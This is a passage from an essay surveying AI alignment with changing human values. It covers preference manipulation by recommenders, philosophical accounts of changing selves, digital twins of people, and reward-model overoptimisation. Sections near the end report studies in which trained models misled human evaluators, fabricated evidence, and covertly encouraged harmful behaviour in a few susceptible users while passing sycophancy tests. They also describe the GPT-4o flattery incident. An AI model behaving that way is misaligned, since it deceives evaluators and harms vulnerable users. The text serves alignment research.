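They illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores its plans as if the person would stay there. Under that assumption, pushing wouldn't clear the path, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent detects this and takes the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, and its average reward was 1.43.

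Freezing a model of someone's preferences and scoring the future with the current reward function are special cases in which the delicate part stays as it is. The general method can also let people's values develop as they would have without the agent's influence, so designers don't have to treat today's values as permanent. In the example of the distrustful patients, the agent would plan as if nothing it did could affect their trust, so it would have no reason to try to change it, even by reassuring them with honest information. The agent would count effects such as higher wages as benefits of teaching, but not the new interests it gave people.

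Removing a system's motive to change users' preferences doesn't prevent it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems that recommend ten kinds of article to ten kinds of user. Users click on what interests them and become more interested in whatever they see. The researchers periodically replaced the least successful systems with copies of the most successful ones, which rewards systems for making users more predictable. When they judged success by a path-specific score instead, users' preferences drifted less and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some.

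The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it seldom do harm. Stability is hard to prove, and it can fail in ordinary ways. For example, an agent might recommend the articles that interest someone most, purely because they are interesting, and those articles may also radicalise that person. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes the distinction between intended outcomes and side effects precise by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Cutting the chain removes the intention, but the outcome may still occur as a side effect.

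Path-specific objectives are also difficult to calculate. Over more than one step, designers can't learn from experiments alone how much of an action's effect passes through people's values, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. Hibbard's agent would have a simulation, but its designers would have to find people's values inside it and separate them from everything else. Hibbard's interviews with modelled people were meant to avoid this work.

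A system that advises millions of people will affect what they value even if it has no motive to do so. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as regulating this influence, with more attention to how people form their values over the long term. Regulators would then need a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation, and neither the date of the values nor the direction of δ provides one.

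## Telling acceptable value change from manipulation

Teachers, friends and swindlers all change what people want, and an AI agent that spent years among people would too. In 2019, Hibbard looked back on his design and agreed with Russell that nobody should use AI to engineer human preferences. He left open how people today would judge futures in which their values had changed.

His acting agent leaves that judgement to present-day people. This works for changes they already want, such as becoming more patient, but it means they judge every change in their values by the values they hold now. Suppose such an agent had served the free citizens of a slaveholding society. Most of them would have rated a world without slavery low, so the agent would have resisted abolition, even if abolitionists were winning the argument.

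Deferring to whatever values people end up with is no safer. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who stop wanting what they cannot have. A girl whose family keeps her out of school may come to feel that she never cared for study, and an agent that served her final preferences could satisfy them by keeping her out of school. Some adaptations are welcome, as when an injured footballer learns to love chess. Donald Bruckner (2009) argued that a person's own appraisal of an adapted preference can show whether it is worth pursuing. But an agent that could manipulate the preference might also be able to manipulate the appraisal.

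### Past, present and future selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered whether past desires still count. A man who longed to be a poet when young may have no interest in poetry at fifty, and few people would think he still has a reason to write poems. Parfit also described a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. In middle age he asks her to release him. It is tempting to side with his younger self, although he, like the would-be poet, has dropped a strong earlier wish.

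Krister Bykvist's "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006) concerns choices that shape the values a person will later use to judge them. For example, someone might expect to prefer being single if she marries, and to prefer being married if she stays single. Bykvist concluded that her feelings about a life she never leads are irrelevant to what she should do. That is sensible advice about marriage, but it would be a dangerous rule for an AI because it could justify altering a man's brain so that he loves his new life, even if the prospect horrified him. His horror would be brief compared with the years of contentment that followed.

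Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that someone facing a choice such as whether to adopt a child should think of herself as a collective of selves with different values, and choose by a weighted average of all their utilities. He rejects the ideas that a person's utilities never really change, that she can rank her possible utility functions with a higher one, and that one of them is the true one.

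Suppose a man rates parenthood 0.5 now but would rate it 0.9 as a parent, and rates a child-free life 0.8 both now and later. If his present and future ratings get equal weight, parenthood scores 0.7 and the child-free life 0.8. The options tie at 0.8 if his future ratings get three-quarters of the weight, and parenthood scores higher if they get more.

The agent's choice therefore depends largely on the weights. Given the earlier ratings for curing a disease and altering people's brains, an agent would choose the alteration once later selves had more than two-thirds of the weight. Designers could give less weight to selves produced by manipulation, but they would first need to know what counts as manipulation.

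The same difficulty affects a popular test for nudges, which are small changes to how someone presents a choice. Under the test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects think it is. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Pettigrew accepts the objection and looks for a replacement test based on his weighted average.

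Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different doubt. Some experiences both teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Paul's example is becoming a vampire. Friends who have done it recommend it, but doing it changed what they care about. Paul argues that, similarly, someone who has never had a child cannot learn how much she would value parenthood by imagining it. She could instead decide whether to have one based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

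Pettigrew replies that people can treat this ignorance like other uncertainty and assign probabilities to the values they might come to have. An AI with a good model of a person might supply better probabilities than that person could. But Hibbard's interviews don't use such probabilities. The simulated judge keeps her present values when she visits a future, so she might see that parents are tired without learning what they love about their lives.

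### Asking a better-informed self

Designers could instead consult an improved version of the person. Roderick Firth (1952) analysed moral judgements in terms of how a fully informed and impartial "ideal observer" would react. Later philosophers gave each person her own ideal adviser, a fully informed version of herself who considers what her actual self should want. In Hibbard's notation, the evaluator history h_x would then be a history that never happens. The adviser might approve of learning to read music and reject brain surgery without treating today's prejudices as final.

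Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) applies this idea to humanity as a whole. An AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they agreed.

One objection is that "knew more" could describe more than one adviser. Suppose she has to know firsthand what it is like to be a monk and a trader. If she lives as a monk first, trading may seem empty to her, and if she trades first, the monastery may seem dull. She could forget the first life before starting the second, but she would have to remember both to compare them, and the order in which the memories returned could affect her verdict. The order in which a person hears arguments can matter too, since accepting one may make them less willing to take another seriously.

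Designers who specify one path of idealisation are therefore partly choosing the answer. They could instead have the AI act only on conclusions that many paths reach. That would probably rule out famine and torture, but might leave open most of the questions on which people's values are changing.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize these choices in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They replace the single reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the AI should follow it. If no such policy exists, they call the situation normatively ambiguous, and designers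 have to decide which reward functions count.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob now scores being shown them at −100 and would never want to see them, even if he later became a believer. As a believer, he would score them at 100 and want more. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur gets

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

over three steps, which is more than it gets by doing nothing. So it turns Bob into a believer. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for permanent changes between two reward functions in a predictable world. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, then a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

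Scoring every step by Bob's initial values prevents this, as Hibbard's use of present-day judges would. But if Bob starts as a believer, the system will keep him one, pulling him back if he drifts away. Scoring by initial values can even lead the system to change someone's values. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial values makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though each step scores −10 by his new values. Hibbard's agent would do the same unless Derek gave enough weight to his later misery when he explored that future.

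Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a weakness in each:

| What scores each step | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's values at that step | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Her values at the end | Earlier selves have no say, so even a one-step plan can favour manipulation |
| Her values at the start | The AI may lock them in, or change her as it changes Derek |
| The values she would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help her improve on them, and may still change her |
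| Her values at that step, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| Her values at that step, if the AI looks only one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still manipulate her |
| One set of values that designers treat as correct | Designers have to choose it, and pursuing it may move her away from it |
| All the values she could come to have | The AI may be able to do nothing |

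Standard training of language models on human ratings resembles scoring by final values, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. This creates an incentive to flatter them or hide information. Looking only one step ahead removes some manipulative plans but encourages others. For example, clickbait attracts clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system that ignores later effects has no incentive to avoid it.

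The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The AI may act only if every self the person could become would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one where switching to any other would not make one self better off without making another worse off. The rule protects Bob, but it would also stop a tutor from teaching a pupil if one of her possible future selves would rather she had stayed ignorant.

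Carroll and colleagues also point out that influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same rewards and transitions. For example, Bob might dread therapy but be grateful for it later. The rewards and transitions could be the same as in the conspiracy case, so a rule that used only this information would have to treat the two cases alike. This is a stronger objection than the weakness of any one rule, because people tell the cases apart by how Bob's mind changes, which is not represented in the rewards. Carroll and colleagues also count it as a limitation that the framework has no direct way to express a person's wishes about how their own values should change.

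Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI already knows every reward function and has a meaningful option of doing nothing. Real systems would have neither. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Penalising shifts in preferences

Two years earlier, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had tried to measure a recommender's influence before deployment. They represented simulated users' tastes as directions on a circle, and each user tended to pick items close to their own direction. All the users started near 130 degrees, but their choices would be more predictable near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes there.

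The researchers recorded 10,000 sequences of ten choices under a mixture of recommenders. They used 7,500 to train a model that inferred users' preferences and predicted how a new recommender would shift them. For comparison, they defined "natural" shifts as the changes that would follow random recommendations. They then trained a recommender to maximise the equally weighted sum of three scores, which measured how well the chosen items suited the user's actual preferences, her initial ones, and those she would have developed naturally.

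The table shows how well the chosen items matched each version, averaged over 1,000 simulated users:

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by giving users things that their original selves would not have liked. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30% for the recommender that planned ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. These recommenders were trained on the simulated users. When the researchers instead trained a penalised recommender on their learned model of users, it scored similarly, at 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43.

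The penalised recommender was trained partly to maximise the measures in the two right-hand columns, so the improvement shows that the penalty worked, but not that the shifts it prevented were bad. The researchers also designed the simulation to give a recommender that planned ahead an incentive to shift users' preferences. Calling the shifts under random recommendations "natural" is generous, because random recommendations also influence people. The penalty would also discourage a recommender from showing someone an article that would rid him of a prejudice, if random articles would have left him with it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and intend the measure as a warning that a system needs investigation.

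### Refining values without replacing them

Some value changes seem unobjectionable because people are only working out more precisely what they already care about. London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that this kind of reflection is worth doing. They start from I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under broad conditions, free information about the world never lowers a rational agent's expected utility.

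They extend Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory, in which actions, events and outcomes are all propositions with a probability and a utility. An agent can therefore split a vague option into more specific ones. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. The two think they must either divide it or fight over it, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

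Let A be the option that looks best now, with utility U₀(A). On reflection, the agent will divide it into two versions with utilities u₁ and u₂, and probabilities q and 1 − q given A. The theorem has two main assumptions. There must be some chance that u₁ and u₂ differ, and the agent must not expect reflection to raise or lower its rating of A on average:

U₀(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]

It follows that E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U₀(A), because the agent can pick the better version instead of accepting the average. Suppose a woman rates moving abroad at 6. She could live in a city or in the countryside, and she expects one to be worth 8 to her and the other 4, but she can't yet tell which. The average is still 6, but reflection lets her choose the version worth 8. If each round of reflection takes the same effort and brings a smaller gain than the one before, she should stop once the expected gain is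 worth less than the effort.

The theorem does not distinguish refining values from corrupting them. London and Mohseni exclude transformed preferences from the start and model only how an agent clarifies commitments it already endorses. The equation does rule out crude manipulation. If the woman foresees that brain surgery will make her love everything, her expected later rating is higher than her present one, and the condition fails. But suppose a persuader secretly tosses a coin and, depending on the result, makes her love cities and hate the countryside, or the reverse. Her expected later rating is still 6, and by her new values she gains 2, the same gain as if she had reflected. Armstrong's example of a robot that rewires people at random showed the same gap in conservation of expected ethics.

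The condition also excludes some welcome changes. For example, someone who takes music lessons because she expects to enjoy concerts more afterwards is predicting that her own ratings will rise. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the new distinctions and leaves out who suggests them. When someone talks a decision through with an AI, the AI suggests many of them.

### Language models and lock-in

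In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether such conversations change what people prioritise. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first spent up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support participants' reasoning without recommending a decision or advocating values. The others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations instead. On a standard questionnaire, all three chatbot groups then gave more priority to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 scale points compared with the readers, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

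By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a persuasive chatbot changed people's moral judgements for two weeks. In both experiments, people's impressions of the chatbot did not reliably indicate how much it had influenced them, so asking users whether they liked or trusted a system may not reveal its effect on them.

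A small push matters more if many people receive it repeatedly. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) discusses the concern that language models amplify some values and suppress others, leading to "value homogenization". Rahman and colleagues found that people's values shifted in a common direction, but did not detect them becoming more alike.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how a feedback loop could make such changes permanent. In their model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from an AI's answer. The AI builds its answer from everyone's opinions, but each person treats it as independent evidence and so counts her own opinion twice. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. If

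(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

the group is certain never to settle on the truth, however much evidence it collects. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough, although people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows. Below the threshold, everyone reaches the truth. The theorem applies to values only loosely, because it needs a correct answer to measure error against. For values, Qiu and colleagues look for a loss of diversity.

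They found one in simulations, where 100 agents run by a small language model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their own views. On all four topics, the agents converged near one extreme. But the agents were told how much to trust the authority, so this is weak evidence about people.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed concepts related to morality, politics or religion in a year of conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates of the effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant. Users may also have changed what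 they used the chatbot for, and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

Personalised models may not solve the problem. Qiu and colleagues argue that they would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, since the loop can also operate between one person and one model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models a similar loop in people's writing and separates the decision to have everyone share a model from the decision to have the model learn from what its users write. Whether a model learns from its users matters for values too, because a model that never did could still influence them but would not feed their changed opinions back to them.

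*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) examines how people reach their judgements, which Carroll's reward functions leave out. It counts a value judgement as inauthentic if it does not reflect the person's own deeper values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might come to think, under unnoticed pressure from an AI, that economic needs should come first. This definition matches the ordinary idea of manipulation better than a comparison of ratings does, but applying it requires identifying a person's own values, and a single conversation may reveal little about them.

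The researchers therefore measured only the potential for harm. The most common severe problem they found in 1.5 million conversations with Claude was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. They also found that some users sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This regret is useful evidence, but users who had been manipulated more thoroughly would not feel it.

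Approval is even less useful. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Although this model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes favoured the more disempowering response.

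## Exploiting errors in a learned model of human values

An agent can score well on human judgements without changing the people who make them. It can find and bring about a future that people would wrongly rate highly, or that its model wrongly predicts they would rate highly. Hibbard's fixed evaluator history h_x stops the agent from gaining by altering the judges, but it doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation, because the judges and the model of them may still be mistaken.

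Suppose the model predicts that Ana would rate a certain future 0.9. If the real Ana would explore that future and rate it 0.4, the model is wrong, and more data about her might correct it. But the real Ana might also rate it 0.9, because she never sees a poisoned river while exploring. A perfect model of Ana would then reproduce her mistake. Neither error requires a riggable learning process or a wrong assumption about Ana's planner.

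### How well models answer for individuals

Researchers build digital twins of real people by giving a language model each person's own words or survey answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a widely used survey of American attitudes), took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did these again. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to predict each person's answers. The table shows how often various predictions matched on 150 survey questions:

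| Source of the prediction | Matches with the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

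People don't always agree with themselves, so researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency, shown in the bottom row. On this measure, the model with the interview and survey answers scores 92%, while giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. The personal data closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, which is more informative than the 92% score.

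The personal data did not help the model predict choices in the economic games, in which players decide, for example, how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The simulated players tended to choose more like people who care only about their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

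Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test using *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. In early tests, twins built from this dataset were 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, but those tests had not compared the twins with models given only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms and their willingness to share misinformation. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1, where 1 means every answer matched exactly. The full twins scored 0.748, models given 14 demographic facts 0.746, models given no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

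The twins were somewhat better than the demographic models at ranking people. The correlation between predicted and real answers, averaged across outcomes, was 0.20 for the twins and 0.145 for the demographic models. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Park and colleagues used a newer model, and their survey questions were closer to the information it had received. They estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to four more. It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the studies comes from better models and how much from easier questions.

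Hibbard's agent averages ratings over many people, so its model of human values might only need to be accurate about groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that needs no interviews and can run on a laptop. On opinion surveys, it predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On other questions from survey families it had seen in training, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change for their distribution to match the real one. But *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a twin can pass at one level of comparison and fail at another. Peng and colleagues' twins missed the average human answer by about 0.35 standard deviations, which makes them roughly as informative about the average as a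 survey of ten people.

Hibbard's function f gives extra weight to improving low ratings, so it also depends on accurate information about the spread of ratings. Simulated people tend to be too alike. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 87% of that of the real answers when the simulations used interview and survey data, and 70% when they used only demographic facts. An agent that relied on such simulations could underestimate how badly the worst-off people would rate a future.

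### From survey answers to unfamiliar futures

All these tests compare a predicted answer with a real one, which is impossible for a future that no one has seen. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and similar subjects, on which most people already have opinions. A judge who explores an unfamiliar world has to form an opinion during the visit, and that opinion will depend on what she notices and how well she understands it. Her own consistency is also a poor standard there, because she could misunderstand a world the same way twice.

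Personal data added least in the new scenarios in Peng and colleagues' studies and the games in Park and colleagues' study, which are probably the closest to this task. Even these involved fairly ordinary choices, and the researchers picked their questions without regard to where the model was wrong. An agent that searches for the highest-rated future will tend to find futures that the model rates too highly, so the model could be inaccurate about the future the agent chooses even if its average accuracy is excellent.

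### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let each option have a true value V and an error X, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent sees only the estimate U = V + X, which is right on average.

The agent now picks the option with the highest estimate out of 1,000. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average. The standard deviation of U is √2, so the winner's expected estimate is 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true value behind an estimate of this kind:

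E(V | U) = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Both variances are 1, so the winner's true value is half its estimate, or about 2.3. The agent expects twice as much as it gets, but it still does much better than it would by choosing at random, which would give 0. Widening the search to a million options would raise the winner's estimate to about 6.9 and its true value to about 3.4.

The result is worse if the agent knows some options less well than others. Suppose it considers 1,000 familiar futures, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. The true values are distributed as before.

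| | Best estimate | Its expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar futures | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Unfamiliar futures | 10.2 | 1.0 |

The agent will almost always choose an unfamiliar future, although the best-looking familiar one is worth nearly three times as much. An ideal Bayesian agent would avoid this by using Gao and colleagues' formula to reduce each estimate according to its uncertainty, giving 2.9 for the familiar future and 1.0 for the unfamiliar one. Hibbard's agent can't fully correct its estimates this way, because it keeps only the most probable environment model. That model may assign probabilities to Ana's answers, but the agent has discarded the other models it would need to judge how wrong those probabilities might be.

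These calculations assume normal errors, for which extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. The paper proves that if the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as an option's estimated value rises without limit, its expected true value falls back to the average of all options. This happens because a huge estimate is much more likely to come from a huge error than from an exceptionally good option.

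Suppose the errors are not normal but follow Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically around 27, so the option with that error usually scores highest regardless of its true value.

| Options searched | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | about 0.1 |
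| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0.004 |

With normal errors a wider search improves the result, but with heavy-tailed errors it removes almost all the benefit of choosing.

Hibbard's ratings run from 0 to 1, so no single error can exceed 1. This limit gives people only limited protection, because the scale covers everything from the worst futures to the best, and a loss of less than 1 can be the difference between a good future and a terrible one. If the best good future is rated 0.9 and one terrible future in a million is mistakenly rated 0.95, an agent that examines them all will choose the terrible one.

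### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models meet this problem when they train a model to score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an output. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. Because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They tested both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which generates n answers and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

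The predicted reward kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model's outputs and the original model's, so it measures how far optimisation has gone. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

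Independent normal errors could not have caused the fall in true value, because with such errors the true value always rises with the estimate. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length has stopped improving them.

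Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much further developers can safely optimise if they collect more data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Developers should therefore let K grow in line with log M. More optimisation than that exploits errors, and less wastes data. For best-of-n, this means that the number of candidate answers should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

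They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation in the peak gain. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some cases, so the gain's slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. By their formula, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Their true reward, like Gao and colleagues', is a network's output, so neither experiment includes people's mistakes about what is good for them.

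### When people approve of the wrong thing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model on human ratings. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Real people then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and were paid more when they were right.

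After training, the evaluators approved more outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly any more of the outputs were correct. The evaluators also accepted wrong outputs more often:

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
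| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the question-answering model in the top row was trained, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all its answers, which is worse than chance. The trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. The evaluators could not follow it and relied on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed.

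Nobody instructed the models to mislead. The models did not change what the evaluators valued, since the evaluators wanted correct answers throughout. A perfect simulation of these evaluators would have approved the same wrong answers.

A model can also adapt to a few people's weaknesses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as drug use, and some would approve if it encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their messages and encourage the behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and toxic language showed no change from the original model.

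The experiment shows that an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. It doesn't show how common susceptible users are, because the users were simulated and the researchers gave the susceptible ones distinctive backgrounds. The finding matters for an agent that models each person on a list separately, because such an agent would know a great deal about what each of them overlooks.

A milder version of the problem reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model tried to please users by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is the company's own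 diagnosis of a single incident, but it fits the experiments and the high user ratings that Sharma and colleagues found for potentially harmful conversations.

### Using several models and trusting them less

One remedy is to train several reward models and average their predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, recommends this because it makes the result less sensitive to any one model's errors. In the example of 1,000 options with normal errors, averaging four models whose errors are independent raises the winner's true value from 2.3 to 2.9. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, four models reach only 2.5, and no number of models can exceed about 2.65.

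Real reward models share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that groups of reward models work better when each model has its own pretraining run than when the models differ only in the final stage of training. Even the more varied groups share some faults, which a language model can exploit. Hibbard's agent would need to keep several environment models to benefit from separate pretraining. Averaging over many simulated people would not replace this, because one program produces all of their answers and may misrepresent all of them in the same way.

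An agent can also give lower scores to options that it is unsure about. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules for doing this are special or approximate cases of one formula:

cautious score = −β log E(e^(−r/β))

Here r is the uncertain reward, and a smaller β makes the agent more cautious. The score approaches the average reward as β grows very large and the worst case as β approaches 0. Suppose two equally credible models predict that Ana would rate a future 1.0 and 0.2. The average is 0.6, but with β = 0.2 the cautious score is about 0.34, so the agent would prefer a future that both models rate 0.5.

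This caution would help with the unfamiliar futures in the earlier table if the agent could estimate its own uncertainty accurately. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which the estimated uncertainty of a group of reward models was only weakly related to their errors. Caution also wouldn't help against an argument that would persuade nearly everyone, because accurate models of the evaluators would all predict a high rating for it. And caution would make the agent reject some unfamiliar futures that people would have been right to want.

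### Limits on optimisation

Developers commonly limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, usually with a penalty on KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It prevented some of the decline but did not raise the gold score the model reached at a given distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the related point that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't fix an unreliable reward signal.

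A KL limit can also fail completely if the errors have heavy tails. Suppose a model behaves normally except in one reply out of 10,000, which gets a mistaken reward of a million. These rare replies raise its average reward by 100. If errors follow the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier, this change in behavior has a KL divergence of about 0.002, a hundredth of the divergence from always picking the better of two answers. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that the rewards looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They expect future sources of reward may be different.

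Averaging the limit over all users creates another gap. Always picking the better of two answers has a KL divergence of 0.19. Suppose developers allow an average of only 0.1 across all conversations. If the model behaves as before with 98% of users, it can use a divergence of 5 with the other 2%, which is enough to pick the best of about 400 answers for them. So a limit that looks strict would permit the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Separate limits for each conversation would close this gap.

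### Fresh data and help for evaluators

New human ratings can correct a reward model in the areas that optimisation has just reached. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

βd log k

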